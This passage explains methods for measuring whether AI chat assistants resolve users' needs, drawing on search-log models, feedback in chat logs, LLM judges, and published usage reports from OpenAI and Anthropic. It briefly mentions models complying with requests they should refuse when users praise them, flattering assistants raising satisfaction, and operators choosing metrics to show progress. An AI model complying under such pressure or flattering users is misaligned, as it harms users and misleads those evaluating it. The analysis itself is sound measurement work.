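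Hassan (2012), in *A Semi-Supervised Approach to Modeling Web Search Satisfaction*, improved the method by taking into account how common success is. The data were more than 10,000 searches by people who had installed a toolbar and said after each search whether it had succeeded. About 80% had. If S is the share of searches that succeed, and L(success) and L(failure) are the likelihoods under the two chains, then

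probability of success = S × L(success) / (S × L(success) + (1 − S) × L(failure))

If a user enters four queries in a row, clicks once and stops, the invented probabilities give L(success) = 0.00162 and L(failure) = 0.00324, so the chains alone favour failure by two to one. But if 80% of all searches succeed, the probability of success is 0.8 × 0.00162 / (0.8 × 0.00162 + 0.2 × 0.00324) = 67%, and the model labels the search a success. Including the success rate made the model significantly more accurate on the toolbar data, and most of the gain was on failed searches.

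Hassan also trained the model on the vast number of unlabelled searches. The model first learns from the labelled searches and estimates the probability of success for each unlabelled one. It then learns again from all the searches, counting one with a 70% chance of success as 0.7 of a success and 0.3 of a failure, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. The unlabelled searches helped most when there were few labelled ones.

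Another test in the same paper is more relevant to resolution, because it checked predictions based on behaviour against whether people's answers were correct. The data came from a game by Ageev and colleagues in which people raced to answer questions by searching the web. Hassan's model correctly predicted whether a player's answer was right 67% of the time, and two rival models did so 68% of the time. Always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 65%. The models had a clearer advantage on a measure that gives correct and incorrect answers equal weight, scoring about 60 out of 100 compared with 40 for guessing. But their accuracy was far below the 82% they could reach when predicting people's judgments of success.

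We would expect this if people who find a wrong answer behave much like people who find a right one. A tenant might search for the deadline, click on a general article, search again, and then find and believe the English rule. This would produce the first sequence in the example, and the model would label the search a success by 2.4 to 1.

### What carries over to a chat log

A reply from an AI assistant usually contains the whole answer, so the user has no list of results to choose from and often nothing to click. The loss of clicks is limited, because the next query was a much better predictor than clicks in *Beyond Clicks*. But clicks did help with users who had failed and not rephrased their query, and chat logs are least informative about these users. In search, leaving without a click helps distinguish some endings from others, but almost all chats end without a click, whether the user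 has the answer or has given up.

Some assistants link to their sources, and their logs may record when users open a link or copy text. These actions are ambiguous too, because a user may open a source to learn more or because the reply looked wrong.

Time is also harder to interpret in chat. A search engine can measure how long a user takes to return after clicking a result, but the long gaps that Yan and colleagues found between chat messages can't all be reading time. Records that combine browsing with assistant use, like those Iannelli and Ai analysed, could provide some of the missing information. If a user searches for the same question a minute after the assistant's reply, the reply probably didn't satisfy them, or at least they wanted to check it.

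Of the search signals, reformulation carries over best to chat, since people also rephrase requests to an assistant. Detecting it by comparing words works less well there, because a follow-up such as "and in Scotland?" can repeat the whole question without sharing any of its words. Interpreting follow-up messages therefore needs its own methods. The distinction between struggling and exploring should still apply, since a user who keeps returning to the first request is more likely to be stuck than one who moves on to other questions.

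An evaluator could also build success and failure chains for chat, with steps such as asking, rephrasing, correcting the assistant and leaving. The numbers from web search would not transfer, because leaving after a single request was a strong sign of failure in 2010 but is normal with an assistant. The evaluator would need new labelled conversations, though a fairly small sample might be enough with Hassan's method of learning from unlabelled ones. The labels should come from checked answers where possible, since a model trained on users' opinions will learn to predict those opinions.

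Search logs also contain clues about the need itself that a chat log may lack. A page of results might show the tenant both an English guide and a Scottish one. If the tenant clicked on the Scottish guide, that would suggest they live in Scotland, even if they never typed it. The assistant's reply covers only English law, so it doesn't give the tenant that choice.

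## Reading follow-up messages in chat logs

Chat logs contain few clicks, but they do contain the user's next message, and people often comment on a reply without being asked. If the tenant had written "the flat is in Glasgow, does that matter?", anyone reading the log could have seen that the first answer left something out. Instead, the tenant wrote "thanks, really clear", which almost any method of reading follow-up messages would take as a sign of success.

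### Five kinds of comment

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) divides such comments into four negative types and one positive type. In the invented examples below, the tenant has asked how long they have to claim compensation, and the assistant has given the English limit of six years.

| Type | What the user does | What the tenant might write |
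|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | Makes the same request again, ignoring the reply | "What's the time limit for claiming against a landlord who didn't protect my deposit?" |
| Correct | Says what is wrong and how to fix it | "No, I need the rule for Scotland" |
| Object without correcting | Says only that the reply is wrong | "That's not right" |
| Ask for clarification | Asks for confirmation, or for something the reply should have included | "Are you sure it's six years?" |
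| Praise | Thanks the assistant or says it did well | "Thanks, really clear" |

The researchers place requests for clarification between praise and the other complaints, because the user seems to think the reply was broadly right. Repeated requests are easy to miss because they look new to anyone who hasn't read the earlier messages.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues checked how often users give feedback in follow-up messages. One of them read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with 25 language models. After discarding conversations that were offensive or not in English, 223 remained, and 77 of them contained feedback. These 77 conversations had 101 feedback comments, made up of 37 repeats, 24 requests for clarification, 18 corrections, 13 plain objections and nine cases of praise. The researchers suggest that praise is rare because users gain nothing by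 thanking the model but may get a better answer by correcting it. A second annotator relabelled part of the sample, and the two annotators' agreement on whether a message contained feedback had a kappa of 0.65.

A language model, Mixtral, did much worse at the same task. It marked 134 passages as feedback, but only 58 of them matched the 101 the researcher had marked. It gave the wrong type to 20 of those 58, although it never confused praise with a complaint. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested a newer model, GPT-4o-mini, in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. It recognized 69% of feedback comments in short excerpts that always ended with one. When it had to label every follow-up message in a full conversation, it found only 36% of the comments, and 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback. Both models are far behind those of late 2026, which may do better, but people also disagree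 about some of these labels.

### Repairs and next steps

Many of Mixtral's apparent mistakes were debatable. One user wrote "I am interested to know how you work", received a general explanation, and then asked "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labelled this as a request for clarification, which would count against the explanation. The researchers thought the user had moved on to a new request.

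One way to classify a follow-up message is to count it as repairing a failure if an ideal reply to the earlier request would have made it unnecessary, and as a next step otherwise. If a tenant asks how to apply to the tribunal and the assistant leaves out the address, "Where do I send it?" is a repair. If the tenant had asked only about the deadline, the same question would be a next step, and perhaps a sign that the answer was useful.

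This test is harder to apply when the user has left out part of the need. "And in Scotland?" would be a repair if the tenant asked it, because an ideal assistant would have asked where the flat was. The same question would be a next step if it came from a landlord in Leeds who was curious about other countries' rules. Liu and colleagues give "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as an example of negative feedback. That is reasonable if the user expected labels from the start, but some people realize they want labels only when they see a first version.

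A study of Cue:, an AI search assistant from the Korean company Naver, shows that some follow-ups are much better signs of failure than others. In *Using LLMs to Investigate Correlations of Conversational Follow-up Queries with User Satisfaction*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) had 72 people use the assistant for set tasks, such as buying a dishwasher or finding out about a housing loan. From 250 exchanges, each with a query, a reply and the next query, the researchers identified seven reasons for continuing and 11 things that people do in a follow-up. When GPT-4 sorted 247 exchanges from the same experiment into these categories, it agreed with the researchers on the reason 74% of the time and on the action 71% of the time.

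Kim and colleagues applied this classifier to 2,061 exchanges from Cue:'s ordinary users in early 2024. Eight trained evaluators had rated the first reply in each exchange on a five-point scale. Users most often continued in order to explore the subject or narrow it down. Ratings were lower when users reworded the request to explain what they meant or gave an opinion of the reply. Among users' actions, criticizing the reply, removing a condition from the request and replacing one condition with another were associated with lower ratings. Users tended to reword requests after replies with too little information, and to give opinions after replies that the evaluators considered untrustworthy.

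By contrast, when users asked for more information about something in the reply, the evaluators were generally satisfied with the reply. This is a reason not to count every request for clarification as a failure, which a simple split between positive and negative feedback does. Leaving these requests out would reduce the negative comments in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' sample from 92 to 68. The two studies also use "clarification" differently, since Kim and colleagues' "clarifying queries" are the user's own rewordings, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues call rephrasing.

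The ratings in Cue came from outsiders, who may have misjudged what the users wanted. The researchers also removed 239 exchanges in which the evaluators could not work out the user's intent or thought the reply had completely failed, so the results cannot show what people write after the worst replies. The classifier's errors are a smaller problem for the main finding, because random mistakes would tend to make the types of follow-up look more alike than they are.

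Rephrasing was a useful clue with voice assistants too, and annotators in the Alexa research considered it when they scored a reply. But people also repeat themselves to voice assistants because of speech recognition errors. Kim and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Jiang, Jeng and He of how people change the words or pronunciation of a voice search after an input error. Someone who repeats a question more slowly may be correcting a recognition error rather than objecting to the answer. Typed chats don't have these errors, so an evaluator who reuses rules from voice logs should check how many of the repeats in those logs followed one.

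### How much feedback a log contains

Two groups looked for feedback in *WildChat* and reached very different figures. *WildChat* contains a million conversations with ChatGPT from people who agreed to share them in return for free access. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to check user messages for nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction. The signs of satisfaction included thanks, praise and evidence that the user had learned something. Those of dissatisfaction included asking for a revision, pointing out a factual error and complaining about too little detail. The criteria came from Lin and colleagues, who had used GPT-4 to find patterns in conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down.

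Of 148,715 conversations with more than one turn, 5,447 contained a sign of satisfaction and 13,582 a sign of dissatisfaction. Shi and colleagues put the total at about 12.8%, which is the sum of the two groups, so the true share is lower if some conversations contained both. GPT-4o's labels agreed with human experts' labels (kappa 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction) about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

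Liu and colleagues labelled by hand every user message after the first in 34 randomly chosen WildChat conversations. In 30 of the conversations (88%), the user's second message contained feedback. The sample is tiny, but chance cannot explain the gap between this figure and Shi and colleagues' 13%. Liu and colleagues used the five types described above, so they counted a request for something missing from the reply, such as labels on a plot, as negative feedback. Shi and colleagues used different criteria, and their software may also have missed a lot of feedback.

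A figure such as "12.8% of conversations contain feedback" therefore depends at least as much on how feedback is defined as on the users. An evaluator who publishes one should include some borderline cases between a repair and a next step, with the label each received.

### Learning from complaints and praise

If follow-up messages reveal which replies failed, developers can use them to train better assistants without paying raters. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried a simple version of this. They ran Mixtral on all of LMSYS-Chat-1M, collected the replies that users had praised, and trained three small language models on about 8,400 of them. A human annotator preferred the trained models' replies to the original models' in roughly 70–80% of comparisons. However, the original models had learned only to continue text, so training on almost any collection of sensible replies might have helped.

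Shi and colleagues also used complaints, treating each reply that a user complained about as the worse one in a pair. GPT-4o summarized what the user seemed to want and used that summary to write a better reply. The dataset has 20,281 pairs, and the researchers report that models trained on it matched users' preferences better.

They measured this partly by having GPT-4o compare replies, using a summary of the user's preferences as a checklist. Without the checklist, GPT-4o did not necessarily favour the reply that matched what the user wanted, so the user's complaint supplied information that GPT-4o had not worked out from the request. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) makes the same claim in its title. A model that does well on this test has learned to give users what they ask for, but its answers may be no more accurate.

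More seriously, Liu and colleagues found that in both LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. The examples they read included users praising the model for complying with requests it should have refused. Some users in LMSYS-Chat-1M were trying to get around the model's safety rules and used praise to encourage it to go further. A developer who rewarded every praised reply would be rewarding some of this compliance.

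The researchers then tested whether the content of a complaint is useful for training. For each of 20,000 conversations in which a user had complained, GPT-4o-mini wrote two new replies, one when it saw only the original request and one when it also saw the failed reply and the complaint. The researchers trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on each set of replies, and repeated the experiment with conversations from each of the two collections.

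| Test | Effect of including the complaint |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench (80 short questions written by people) | Higher scores in three of four comparisons, for example 6.38 to 6.86, and almost no change in the fourth |
| WildBench (longer, more complex requests from real users) | Lower scores in all four comparisons, for example 51.7 to 31.8 |

A simpler method, which trained models toward replies that users praised and away from replies that led to complaints, had equally inconsistent results. It lowered Vicuna's WildBench score from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS data but raised Mistral's from −19.0 to 11.7 with WildChat data.

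One possible explanation from Liu and colleagues is that WildBench requests tend to be clear and complete. A model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow such instructions less closely. This fits the distinction between a need and the words that express it. If the tenant had written "No, I need the rule for Scotland", that would be excellent evidence of what this tenant needed, but a model that learned from it to answer every question about deposits with Scottish law would be worse for most people in Britain. It would be better for the model to learn to ask where the flat is, but it can't learn that from a rewritten answer.

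Liu and colleagues also used a reward model to compare the two versions of the new replies. Given only the original request, the model scored the version written without the complaint higher 81% of the time. When it was also given the complaint, each version scored higher about half the time. A reward model that scores a reply against only the user's first message can therefore penalize the reply for including what the user later turned out to want.

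### OpenAI's good-to-bad ratio

The largest published measurement of this kind comes from OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which randomly sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and chose one message from each. The sample covers logged-in adults on personal plans. It excludes deleted conversations and users who had opted out of sharing their messages for training.

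To protect privacy, nobody on the research team read the messages. Software removed personal details, and GPT-5 then received each message with up to ten earlier messages and the next two, normally ChatGPT's reply and the user's response to it. GPT-5 labelled the interaction "good", "bad" or "unknown" based on any satisfaction or dissatisfaction expressed in the user's response.

Among interactions labeled good or bad, the share labeled good rose from about 75% in late 2024 to just over 80% by July 2025.

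The ratio varied a lot by topic. It was above seven for self-expression, which includes chit-chat, role play and talk about relationships. It was 2.7 for technical help, such as programming and mathematics, and 1.7 for multimedia, which is mostly creating and analysing images. When the researchers divided messages by purpose, requests for information or advice did substantially better than requests to produce something.

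Some of these differences may reflect how easily users can spot a failure. People can see at once that a picture has the wrong number of chairs, and code that doesn't run produces an error message. Chit-chat offers fewer ways to be wrong. An error the user doesn't notice, like the tenant's wrong deadline, would probably get the label "good". The ratios therefore don't show that ChatGPT is better at giving advice than at writing code.

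The overall level is also hard to interpret, because other studies found far more complaints than praise. Shi and colleagues counted 3.4 dissatisfied messages for every satisfied one in WildChat, whose users were also talking to OpenAI's models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found ten negative comments for each positive one in their hand-labelled sample, or 3.4 if only corrections and plain objections count as negative.

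Newer models and a different group of users could explain part of this reversal, and the definition of "good" could explain a lot of it. GPT-5 would label many more interactions good if it counted a cheerful next question as a sign of satisfaction than if it required thanks or praise. OpenAI published the prompts for its other classifiers but not for this one, so outsiders cannot check which definition it used or apply the same measure to another assistant.

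The trend is more informative than the level, since the same classifier appears to have labelled the whole period. Better replies are a plausible cause of the rise, but the mix of requests also changed. Requests for information or advice, which have a higher ratio, grew from about 46% of messages in July 2024 to 52% in June 2025. This shift probably had little effect. If these requests had a constant ratio of five and all others three, the overall ratio would rise only from about 3.7 to 3.8. A friendlier assistant could also have raised the ratio, since people in Naveed and Fain's experiment were more satisfied with the versions that flattered them.

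The ratio also ignores interactions labelled "unknown", so a ratio of four to one could mean 80% good and 20% bad, or 8% good, 2% bad and 90% unknown.

### Conversations that end in silence

No conversation contains a comment on its final reply, because a comment would start another turn. This makes resolution harder to measure, since the final reply is often the one that meets the user's need. Many conversations also have only one reply. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, only 334,319 of the million conversations were long enough to contain feedback, and Mixtral detected it in 115,312 of them, so about 88% of the collection has no detected feedback.

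Users may leave without a follow-up message because they have their answer, the chat equivalent of good abandonment in web search. But users also often say nothing after a bad reply. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared their results with 100 chatbot conversations from 2019, in which annotators had found 48 errors by the chatbot but only 11 comments from users, so more than three-quarters of the errors drew no comment. Those users were chatting casually and had little reason to correct the bot. Someone who needs an answer may be more persistent.

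Even people with a real purpose may not explain what went wrong. In an interview study, *Feedback by Design* (2026), one participant said that "explaining why [a response is wrong] is hard", and another rarely gave an AI any feedback. Some users abandoned the conversation and started again. If they start again in a new thread, the failed conversation ends there, and only a method that links threads would find the second attempt.

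This invented example shows how much depends on the interpretation of silence. An operator classifies 10,000 conversations, each with one need, by the user's last comment on the assistant's answers. It then adds "Did that help?" to the end of every reply and collects another 10,000 conversations. The answers are otherwise identical and resolve the same share of needs, but more users now comment on them.

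| | Before | After adding "Did that help?" |
|---|---|---|
| Last comment was praise | 500 | 900 |
| Last comment was a complaint | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| No comment | 8,500 | 7,600 |
| **Resolution rate if silence means success** | **90%** | **85%** |
| **Resolution rate if silence means failure** | **5%** | **9%** |
| **Resolution rate if silence is missing data** | **33%** | **37.5%** |

The estimate for the original assistant ranges from 5% to 90%. The new question makes the assistant look worse under one interpretation and better under the other two, even though it resolves needs just as well as before. An operator who wanted to show progress could choose an interpretation under which the assistant appears to improve.

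Treating silence as missing data has the same weakness as a survey that few people answer. If dissatisfied users are more likely to comment, as the rarity of praise suggests, 33% is too low. Treating silence as success avoids that problem but counts every uncorrected error and every user who gave up as a success.

As with surveys, checking a random sample of the silent cases gives a better estimate. The overall resolution rate is

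rate = 0.05 × p + 0.10 × c + 0.85 × s

where p, c and s are the shares of needs resolved in conversations that ended with praise, a complaint and no comment. If experts checked 400 silent conversations, contacting users where the need was unclear, and found that the assistant had resolved 260 of the needs, s would be 65%. Taking praise and complaints at face value, so that p is 100% and c is 0%, the overall rate would be 60%, with a margin of error of about four points for chance.

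Praise can follow a wrong answer, as the tenant's did, and a complaint may lead to a reply that solves the problem. Liu and colleagues' reward model ranked the assistant's next reply above the one that had caused the complaint in 58% of cases from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 74% from WildChat. These figures suggest that some complaints lead to a better reply and many don't, though they don't measure how many needs the new replies resolved.

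In the example, though, such errors make little difference. If only 80% of the praised conversations had succeeded, and 20% of those that ended with a complaint had also succeeded, the estimate would rise from 60% to 61%. A ten-point error in s would change the estimate by 8.5 points. An operator with a log like this would therefore improve the estimate more by checking a few hundred silent conversations than by building a better detector of praise and complaints.

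## Having a language model grade whole conversations

A language model can read every conversation in a log, including those that end without feedback from the user, and decide whether the assistant met the user's need. Researchers call a model used this way an LLM judge. It is cheap enough to run on an entire log, but evaluators can't interpret the results without knowing how often it is wrong.

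### Rubric, transcript, verdict and check

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Write a rubric that defines a resolved need and says how to label awkward cases, such as partial answers and justified refusals.
2. Show the judge the full transcript, since a later turn may correct an earlier mistake or introduce a new one.
3. Ask for a label and the reason for it.
4. Have people label a random sample without seeing the judge's verdicts, then compare the two sets of labels.

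A simple rubric might cover only whether the assistant gave the user the information they wanted. A judge using it would probably label the Glasgow tenant's conversation "resolved", because the replies are clear and the tenant said thanks. Suppose the rubric also requires a list of any facts about the user that the answer depends on but that are missing from the transcript. A judge with the knowledge that tenancy law differs within Britain could then list the tenant's location as missing and choose "unclear".

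That is an advantage over methods based on users' behaviour, since the tenant did nothing to reveal the problem. But the judge would also choose "unclear" for every tenant in England who didn't mention where they lived, although the answer was right for them. The evaluator would have to contact some of the users graded "unclear" to find out where they lived.

Checking a judge's reasons helps show whether a correct label was a lucky guess. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of artificial conversations. One conversation in each pair had a flaw planted in a single turn, where the assistant contradicted itself, forgot an earlier instruction, or answered an ambiguous question without asking what the user meant, much as the tenant's assistant did. A judge got credit only if it chose the better conversation, found the flawed turn and named the type of flaw.

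Weaker judges tended to label every flaw as the same type, so they could choose the right conversation without correctly identifying what was wrong with the other one. An evaluator can run a smaller version of this test by reading the reasons the judge gives for a sample of its correct labels. Rewriting the prompt for a mid-ranked judge did not make it competitive with the best judges at its price.

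### Learning a rubric from rated conversations

A rubric written in advance may not fit how people use a particular assistant. Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, therefore had GPT-4 derive one from conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Their method, called SPUR, uses three prompts:

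1. **Extract.** GPT-4 reads a conversation and its rating, and gives up to three reasons why the user was satisfied or dissatisfied.
2. **Summarize.** GPT-4 condenses the reasons into ten signs of satisfaction and ten of dissatisfaction. There are too many reasons for one prompt, so it works in batches and updates the list each time.
3. **Score.** For a new conversation, GPT-4 decides whether each sign is present. If it is, GPT-4 rates its likely effect on the user's satisfaction from 1 to 10. The overall score is the total for satisfaction minus the total for dissatisfaction.

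For Microsoft's Bing Copilot, the signs of satisfaction included thanks and follow-up questions, and the signs of dissatisfaction included a sudden end to the conversation. In the tenant's case, GPT-4 might give 8 for thanks, 7 for positive feedback and 5 for the follow-up question, and find no sign of dissatisfaction. The total of 20 would correctly predict a thumbs up, but the tenant's need would still be unresolved. Microsoft presents SPUR as a way to capture the feedback that people give in their messages, so, like the methods in the previous section, it can miss an unresolved need when those messages are positive.

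SPUR predicted users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings with an F1 score of 75.4 out of 100, using a rubric learned from about 400 Copilot conversations. GPT-4 scored 68.3 without a rubric and 61.9 when it saw two rated examples instead. A reward model scored 52.7, which is more evidence against using such models to measure how a conversation went. A simple statistical model that used a numerical summary of each conversation's text came close to SPUR, scoring 73.3. SPUR's main advantage over that model is that a developer can see which signs produced a score.

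The Copilot rubric worked less well on three collections of dialogues about bookings and film recommendations. Lin and colleagues then learned a new rubric for each collection, which raised F1 by 9% to 21%. In one of the booking collections, eight of the ten signs of dissatisfaction were new, including failed bookings and false confirmations. An evaluator should therefore learn a separate rubric for each assistant, and probably update it when the assistant gains new functions.

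A rubric learned from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings reflects the users who click them, and one learned from survey answers would likewise reflect the people who reply. The researchers built fast detectors for thanks and complaints and ran them on a week of Copilot conversations. Feedback in users' messages was more negative than the thumbs ratings.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval*, found a way to use language models to develop criteria without needing them to score each new message. Their method, PRAISE, works as follows:

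1. GPT-4 proposes criteria, such as "User declines with 'No'".
2. Another language model writes five example messages for each criterion.
3. Software measures how close each real message is in meaning to these examples.
4. A simple statistical model learns to combine the similarities into a label of satisfied, neutral or dissatisfied.
5. GPT-4 sees which criteria improved the predictions and which did not, then proposes more.

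PRAISE had F1 scores between 57 and 64 on collections of booking and film dialogues like those in the SPUR tests, compared with 32 to 42 for SPUR. The comparison is unfair to SPUR, which was designed to give whole conversations one of two labels, while this test required one of three labels for each message. PRAISE is only slightly more accurate than an earlier model that did not use written criteria, which scored between 55 and 63, but PRAISE shows which criteria led to each label. Measuring resolution with PRAISE would still require combining the labels for individual messages into a judgment of the whole conversation.

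### Reading a score from inside the model

*BoRP* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from the Chinese company Alibaba that scores whole conversations without asking the model to write a verdict. The model processes each conversation twice, once with a prompt describing a satisfied user and once with a prompt describing a dissatisfied one. Subtracting one set of the model's internal values from the other removes most of what they share, such as the topic. A statistical model then converts the difference into a score from 1 to 5.

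Experts scored 700 real conversations to train and test BoRP. Agreement between BoRP and the experts was 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.62 when the same language model wrote out its scores, and 0.73 when a larger model did so. Written scores tended to cluster in the middle of the scoring scale. A smaller version of BoRP matched the larger model's agreement at about $4 per 100,000 conversations, compared with $124 for the larger model.

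These figures measure how well the method reproduces experts' reading of a transcript. The experts followed a rubric drafted by a language model and did not ask users whether they had what they needed. On a public dataset with separate ratings for four qualities, BoRP's agreement was lowest for correctness (0.50), the quality that matters most for resolution. Sun and colleagues also warn that BoRP may work less well when the user gives no explicit feedback, particularly in single-turn conversations.

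BoRP omits the middle of long conversations to save money, and doing so did not reduce its agreement with the experts. The omission could still be risky when measuring resolution. If the tenant had mentioned Glasgow in the fifth of ten messages, a judge that skipped that message could not tell that the English deadline was wrong.

### Anthropic's task-success measure

The largest published use of an LLM judge to measure success comes from the AI company Anthropic. In its January report on how people use its assistant Claude, Anthropic (2026) had Claude judge whether Claude had completed the user's task. The data, from one week in November 2025, were a million conversations on Claude.ai, its chat service, and a million records from its API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software.

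| | Judged successful |
|---|---|
| All Claude.ai conversations | 67% |
| All API records | 49% |
| Claude.ai: managing personal life and everyday tasks | 78% |
| Claude.ai: developing software | 61% |

Each API record contains one request and one reply, which may come from the middle of a longer exchange. Anthropic suggests that success is higher on Claude.ai because users can clarify what they want and correct mistakes. This is plausible, but API customers also bring different tasks, and the judge isn't shown whether the next exchange solved the problem. If Claude finds a bug in one exchange and fixes it in the next, the first may look like a failure. Anthropic could test the effect of this missing context by having the judge grade single exchanges from Claude.ai conversations. If their success rate were also close to the API's 49%, the gap would be largely due to how much of each conversation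 the judge was given.

Longer tasks had lower success rates. In the API data, the rate fell from around 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% for those that would take five hours or more. On Claude.ai it fell more slowly. Claude also estimated how long each task would take, so both the success rates and the task lengths depend on its reading of the transcript.

Users choose what to ask, and may avoid tasks they expect the model to fail. Anthropic notes that a better model might not raise the measured rate, because people may then give it harder work. The same problem affects any resolution rate calculated from ordinary use.

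Anthropic checked the judge on Claude.ai data by comparing the judge's labels with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts. It had permission to read these conversations because users had given feedback on them. For API data, it used internal and artificial examples. A simple classifier for task success matched the human ratings better than a more complex one, and Anthropic chose not to have the judge reason step by step before labeling task success. This result is a reason to test a short rubric before assuming that a detailed one will be better.

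Anthropic says that none of its measures is exact and claims only "directional accuracy" for them. It does not report how often the success judge was wrong, so readers can't correct the 67% for errors. The company nevertheless uses the success rates to estimate how much AI could raise US productivity growth. Multiplying the time saved on each task by its success rate lowers the estimate from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 with Claude.ai data, or 1.0 with API data. This calculation depends on the rates themselves, not just on how the tasks rank, so if the judge is too generous, both adjusted estimates are too high.

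In a March follow-up, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The judge was about 5 percentage points more likely to label the experienced users' conversations successful. The difference was about 3 points when comparing conversations about the same narrowly defined task, and 4 after also controlling for the model, type of use and country.

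People may learn to use Claude better, but early users may also have been more skilled from the start, and people who got poor results may have stopped using it. The judge could also be overrating experienced users' conversations. These users were more likely to refine work with Claude over several turns, which may produce more signs of success even when the result is no better.

### Do judges agree with users?

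A judge can agree well with experts who read the same transcript and still estimate the user's satisfaction poorly. The *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* tests this with 6,474 replies that 90 users had rated from 1 to 5. For each reply, the judge received the conversation up to that point but not the user's next message.

| Method | Correlation with users' scores |
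|---|---|
| Judges without the user's history | 0.13 to 0.21 |
| The user's score for a similar earlier reply | 0.33 |
| Judge with a summary of the user's history | 0.36 |

One of the judges without a history used a SPUR-style rubric and scored 0.13. SPUR relies heavily on how users react, but in this test the judge had to predict the reaction.

The summary of a user's history described what they wanted from a reply and what separated a 3 from a 4, or a 4 from a 5, in their earlier ratings. It was based on their ratings for other kinds of task, so the judge did not see the user's other ratings for the kind it was grading. Reusing an old score without judging the new reply worked almost as well, so much of the improvement may come from knowing whether someone is a generous or a harsh rater.

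The main tests used a small language model with 8 billion parameters. In a subset of 20 users, a stronger model reached a correlation of 0.42, which explains less than a fifth of the variation in scores. The participants were mostly students and wrote in Chinese. Most of their ratings were high, which makes a strong correlation harder to achieve. The result may not apply to other tasks, but it is a good reason not to treat a judge's score as a particular user's opinion.

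In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) had similar results with a tool that writes research reports tailored to each user. They interviewed 21 computer science researchers who brought their own questions. The tool described each researcher's interests, proposed ways to tailor the report, and wrote it. The participants were satisfied with 73% of its output. Their complaints included reports that were too vague, had an unsuitable format or ignored requirements.

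Balepur and colleagues then gave four LLM judges the information the participants had seen, a definition of the problem to look for and six examples. For every output a participant disliked, the test included two that the same person liked, so always guessing "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. None of the judges did significantly better than that. The researchers acknowledge that another prompt or a specially trained model might succeed.

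When users complain that a report is too vague or ignores a requirement, they often mean that it doesn't give them enough information. A judge that can't predict such complaints will probably miss some unresolved needs, although it can disagree with users about satisfaction and still be right about resolution.

User history could help a judge measure resolution, but the useful details differ from those that help predict scores. Knowing that the tenant once asked about bin collections in Glasgow would help more than knowing that they usually give a score of 5. The evaluator would need permission to use earlier conversations, and the judge would have to consider that the user might have moved.

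### Correcting for the judge's errors

An evaluator who measures the judge's errors can correct the resolution rate it reports. Suppose a judge labels 70% of the needs in a large log "resolved". Experts check a random sample of 500 needs from the log, contacting users where necessary, and get the following invented results.

| | Truly resolved | Truly unresolved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge says resolved | 270 | 80 | 350 |
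| Judge says unresolved | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| **Total** | **300** | **200** | **500** |

The judge's sensitivity, the share of resolved needs it labels correctly, is 270 / 300 = 0.9. Its specificity, the share of unresolved needs it labels correctly, is 120 / 200 = 0.6. It agrees with the experts on 78% of the sample but labels 40% of the unresolved needs as resolved.

The needs labelled "resolved" are a mixture of true successes and missed failures. If p is the true resolution rate, then

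share labelled resolved = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (share labelled resolved + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here, p = (0.70 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.50 = 60%. The judge overestimated the resolution rate by 10 percentage points because it wrongly marked more conversations as resolved than as unresolved.

The experts' sample alone already produced this estimate, since 300 of its 500 needs were resolved, with a margin of error of about 4.3 points. Adding the judge's labels for the rest of the log reduces the margin to about 3.6 points. That is a small gain for grading perhaps a million conversations, so an evaluator who wants only one overall figure may not need a judge.

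The formula is more useful for conversations that the experts haven't checked. If the judge labels 76% of needs "resolved" the following month, the corrected rate is (0.76 + 0.6 − 1) / 0.50 = 72%. A rise of six points in the judge's rate corresponds to a rise of 12 points in the true rate. As long as the judge's error rates stay the same, the difference it reports equals the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1.

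The margin of error for the 72% is about six points. Grading more conversations would hardly reduce it, because most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the judge's error rates with only 500 checks. To reduce it, the evaluator would have to check more needs by hand.

The correction applies only to the overall rate, so it can't show which conversations labelled "resolved" were failures. It also requires exactly two labels, so an evaluator who uses "partly resolved" or "unclear" has to combine categories first or use a version of the formula that covers each type of mistake.

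### When the correction fails

The corrected rate can be badly wrong if the checked sample differs from the conversations being measured. In the example, it would be 50% if the specificity were 0.5 instead of 0.6, and 67% if it were 0.7. Conversations that users have rated are convenient to check, but they may be easier to judge than unrated ones because the user has often said what was wrong. Error rates from a sample like the one Anthropic used might therefore not hold for the whole log.

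Error rates can also differ between groups within a log, which can create a difference where none exists. Suppose that Claude truly succeeded in 60% of both personal and software conversations, and that the judge recognized 90% of the successes in each. A broken program often produces an error message, so suppose the judge caught 82.5% of the software failures but only 40% of the personal ones. The shares labelled successful would then be

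software: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.175 × 0.4 = 61%

personal: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 78%

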